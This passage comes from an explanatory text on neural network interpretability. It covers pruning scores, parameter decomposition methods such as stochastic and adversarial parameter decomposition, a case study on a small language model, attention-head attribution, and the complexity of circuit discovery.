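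$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i \, \Delta w_i + \frac12 \sum_i h_{ii} \, (\Delta w_i)^2 + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij} \, \Delta w_i \, \Delta w_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$ and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. At the end of training, the gradients are close to zero, so we can drop the first sum. If we also ignore the terms for pairs, removing weight $i$, which means changing it by $-w_i$, raises the loss by about

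$$\Delta L_i \approx \frac12 h_{ii} \, w_i^2.$$

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed this score around 1990 for deciding which weights to delete from a network. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 2 scores 0.25, while a weight of 5 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.125. The score also solves the scaling problem, because multiplying a weight by a million and compensating for it elsewhere divides its curvature by a trillion, which leaves the score unchanged.

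It doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. The table shows two tiny networks that each output 1 when their input is 1. The loss is the squared change in that output.

| Output | Weights | Loss after removing either one | Loss after removing both |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $\min(1,\ w_1 + w_2)$ | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $1 + w_1 + w_2$ | 5 and −5 | 25 | 0 |

In the first network, either weight is enough on its own, like the two OR switches in the seven-switch example. In the second, the weights cancel out, so both look very important even though the network could work without the pair. In both networks, the second-order scores exactly match the results of removing one weight at a time, including their mistakes. Adding a term for the pair corrects the estimate for the cancelling weights, but a million weights form about 500 billion pairs. The pair term doesn't help with the redundant weights, because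 the function is flat around its current weights, so all its derivatives there are zero.

An investigator can also score groups of weights for a single input. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) looked for the filters behind an image classifier's mistakes. A filter is a small group of weights that the network applies across the whole picture. For each misclassified picture, the researchers averaged the size of the loss gradient over each filter's weights, then looked for filters whose average was unusually large compared with their averages on other pictures. Switching off about 30 of the highest-scoring filters corrected 12% of the misclassified pictures. Switching off more filters corrected fewer pictures, presumably because the network also needed some of those filters to get the right answer.

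### Splitting the weights into components

Olah's proposal to read weights like the code of a program works best if the weights divide into parts that a person can study separately. Single weights are often the wrong parts. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights form the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

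The first matrix on the right adds the two inputs and sends the sum to both outputs. The second subtracts one input from the other and sends the difference to the first output. If the layer receives (1, 1), the difference is zero, so only the first matrix contributes to the output, and if it receives (1, −1), the sum is zero, so only the second does.

Single weights don't show this. Both matrices connect the second input to the first output, but the two connections cancel out, so $W$ has a zero there, as if the connection didn't exist.

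We could split $W$ in other ways, such as into its columns, but then both columns would be active on both inputs. If the data consist only of inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting $W$ into a sum and a difference gives a shorter description of what happens on each input.

Parameter decomposition searches for splits like this, in which the components add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for each input, and each is as simple as possible. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained the components so that those alone would reproduce the output.

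*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three weaknesses of that version. Every component was as large as the network, so storing 1,000 components took 1,000 times the network's memory. Researchers had to choose how many components to keep for each input, and the method worked only within a narrow range. Gradients also often gave a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

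Their own method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads one pattern $v_c$ from the layer's input and writes one pattern $u_c$ to its output, as both matrices in the example above do. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but each of its subcomponents needs only 1,536. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for networks that pack many computations into the same space.

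### Causal importance

For each input $x$, a subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the investigator can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that they can't remove any of it. The rule for removal is

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big) r_c, \qquad W'(x, r) = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The network with weights $W'$ should give nearly the same output as the original for every choice of the $r_c$.

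Measuring the importances directly would take far too many runs, so a small additional network learns to predict them. Training penalises high importances, which lowers them, and also penalises changes in the output, which raises the importances of the subcomponents needed to preserve the output. The stochastic method draws the $r_c$ at random in each training step. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks on which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested it.

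Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test. We could pass it by inventing a separate subcomponent for every input in the training data, designed to give the right output for that input alone. The explanation would then be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The stricter rule excludes it, because the subcomponents invented for other inputs would interfere as soon as they were partly switched on.

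The stricter rule also handles the weights of 5 and −5. They can be removed together but not separately, so both count as important.

### Choosing the worst ablations

Random choices of $r_c$ can miss serious errors. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0, but removing any one of them shifts the output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. If each is removed by a random amount, these shifts mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.3. An opponent who removed only the 5,000 that shift the output upwards would move it by 50.

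*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore adds an adversarial search to the training. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to find the removals that change the output most, then trains the subcomponents and importances so that these removals change it less. The search can remove only what the method has rated unimportant, so a large change in the output means that the rating was wrong. Like other gradient searches, it can miss a combination of removals that has no effect until all of them are made, so finding no harmful combination doesn't prove that none exists.

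VPD also has a penalty that encourages it to separate unrelated mechanisms, which can otherwise end up in a single subcomponent. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on $N$ inputs is roughly $N \log_2(1 + N)$. One subcomponent used on 1,000 inputs adds about 9,970, while two subcomponents, each used on a different 500 inputs, add about 8,970 in total.

### What VPD found in a small language model

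Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the embeddings, which translate between tokens and lists of numbers, and decomposed the other 28 million weights. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with about 10,000 in use. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text.

The table shows how well the model still predicted the next token with various parts removed. Its last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

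| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each kept in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The 9% in the bottom row looks worse than it is, because a language model improves fastest early in training. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.99 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter. That is a fairly good result for using about 2% of the subcomponents, but the error is too large to call the explanation complete.

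The gap is bigger when the opponent searches for harmful removals. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of predictions is from another and is zero when they are identical. After 20 steps of this search, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so the model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every attack. In the example with 10,000 tiny shifts, a description that ignored the shifts would be accurate in nearly every situation anyone cared about. But the researchers don't know how much resistance is enough, and they suspect their method could achieve substantially more than it does now.

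Other evidence suggests that the subcomponents are more than a product of the method's settings. When the researchers made between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available, the network still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count. They also tested transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate a network's own layers with only a few units active at a time. Transcoders used more units whenever more were available, often splitting one general unit into several specialised ones. VPD also reached a given loss with fewer active parts than transcoders under the usual training objectives, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched.

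### Six subcomponents or 150

In one experiment, the model read "The princess lost" and gave the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of subcomponents behind this prediction and found six that raised the probability to 0.895 when everything else was completely removed.

The six subcomponents form two simple pathways. One carries the information that the person is female from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely to come next. Removing only the subcomponent at the end of the first pathway from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", which is good evidence for this part of the account.

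But when the opponent could choose which of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The explanation had to include 150 subcomponents to withstand this attack even partly, and the opponent could still lower the probability to 0.443. Many of the extra subcomponents probably suppress other predictions, which is unnecessary when everything that might produce those predictions has been removed.

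The seven-switch example had a similar gap between the four switches and the six that seemed sufficient. The short explanation correctly identifies what can produce the answer on its own, and the longer one comes closer to identifying what the model needs when the rest of the model is present.

A test with brackets shows that short explanations can be misleading. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output subcomponents of layer 1's attention at that position from the original model lowered this to 0.015. Removing them from the short explanation, which leaves out the rest of the model, kept the probability at almost 1, so they appeared irrelevant.

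Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model, changing one subcomponent's output so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a behaviour that involves unusually few subcomponents. Their pathway diagrams use gradients, which can underestimate an effect where a function is saturated. The diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them.

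### Scoring attention heads and changes to weights

Many investigators score larger units such as attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. We can search over heads with the same methods we use for input variables, using masks that remove heads instead of words. Butler and colleagues did this with ProxySPEX on a question-answering task and found interactions between heads both within and across layers. Using these interactions, they could remove more heads without losing accuracy than they could by scoring each head separately. In the search for arithmetic mentioned earlier, however, one score per part did about as well as ProxySPEX, which suggests that interactions don't always matter this much.

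Treating a head as one unit assumes that the network divides its work by head. In VPD's language model, two subcomponents together direct attention to recent tokens, and both span several heads. Removing their interaction from the calculation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Someone who removed one head at a time could miss this shared mechanism, because the other heads would still perform much the same function.

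In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each component instead of calculating it from single removals or gradients. At each training step, they choose a random number $k$ and keep roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores. They replace the others with their values from a different input, then adjust the scores to preserve the original behaviour. Because $k$ changes at each step, training produces a single ranking that should work for explanations of any size.

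On a public benchmark for finding the parts of language models behind particular tasks, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's scores have no upper limit and depend mostly on large sets of components. On their own measure, which rewards small sets, the method was best or close behind Integrated Gradients. Like other single scores, a ranking can't show redundancy, where either of two components would be enough.

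The method can also be applied to the differences between two versions of a language model. In one such case, restoring 1–2% of the weights to their earlier values removed one trained behaviour while largely preserving the abilities tested. This shows that a small set of weight changes is enough to control the behaviour, but other sets might work too.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A circuit is a group of units that produces a behaviour. It is sufficient for an input if the network still gives the same output with all the other units set to zero. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how much computation it takes to find such circuits in multilayer networks.

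Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of units is NP-hard. The problem remains intractable for networks with only a few layers. Some versions are harder still, including ones that require the circuit to work on every possible input. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, many of these problems have no efficient algorithm even for a good approximation. Like the results on sufficient reasons, these are worst-case proofs.

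Greedy deletion is less reliable for circuits than for input variables. If two units cancel out, they can be removed only together, so an algorithm that tests them one at a time will keep both. VPD's stricter definition avoids this problem because it counts a set as sufficient only if the output is also preserved when any combination of the other subcomponents is added back. But checking a set then takes more than a single run. With 100 other subcomponents, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, even if each subcomponent is either fully present or fully absent.

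Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest problems that a computer can solve efficiently. One is to find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one known breaking point, meaning a unit whose removal makes the circuit fail. The investigator can list the units in any order and remove them from the front. The network works with every unit in place and usually fails once all of them are removed, so removing one of the units along the way must break it. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a unit among a million in about 20 runs. The circuit may still contain many units it doesn't need, and a different order may give a different breaking point.
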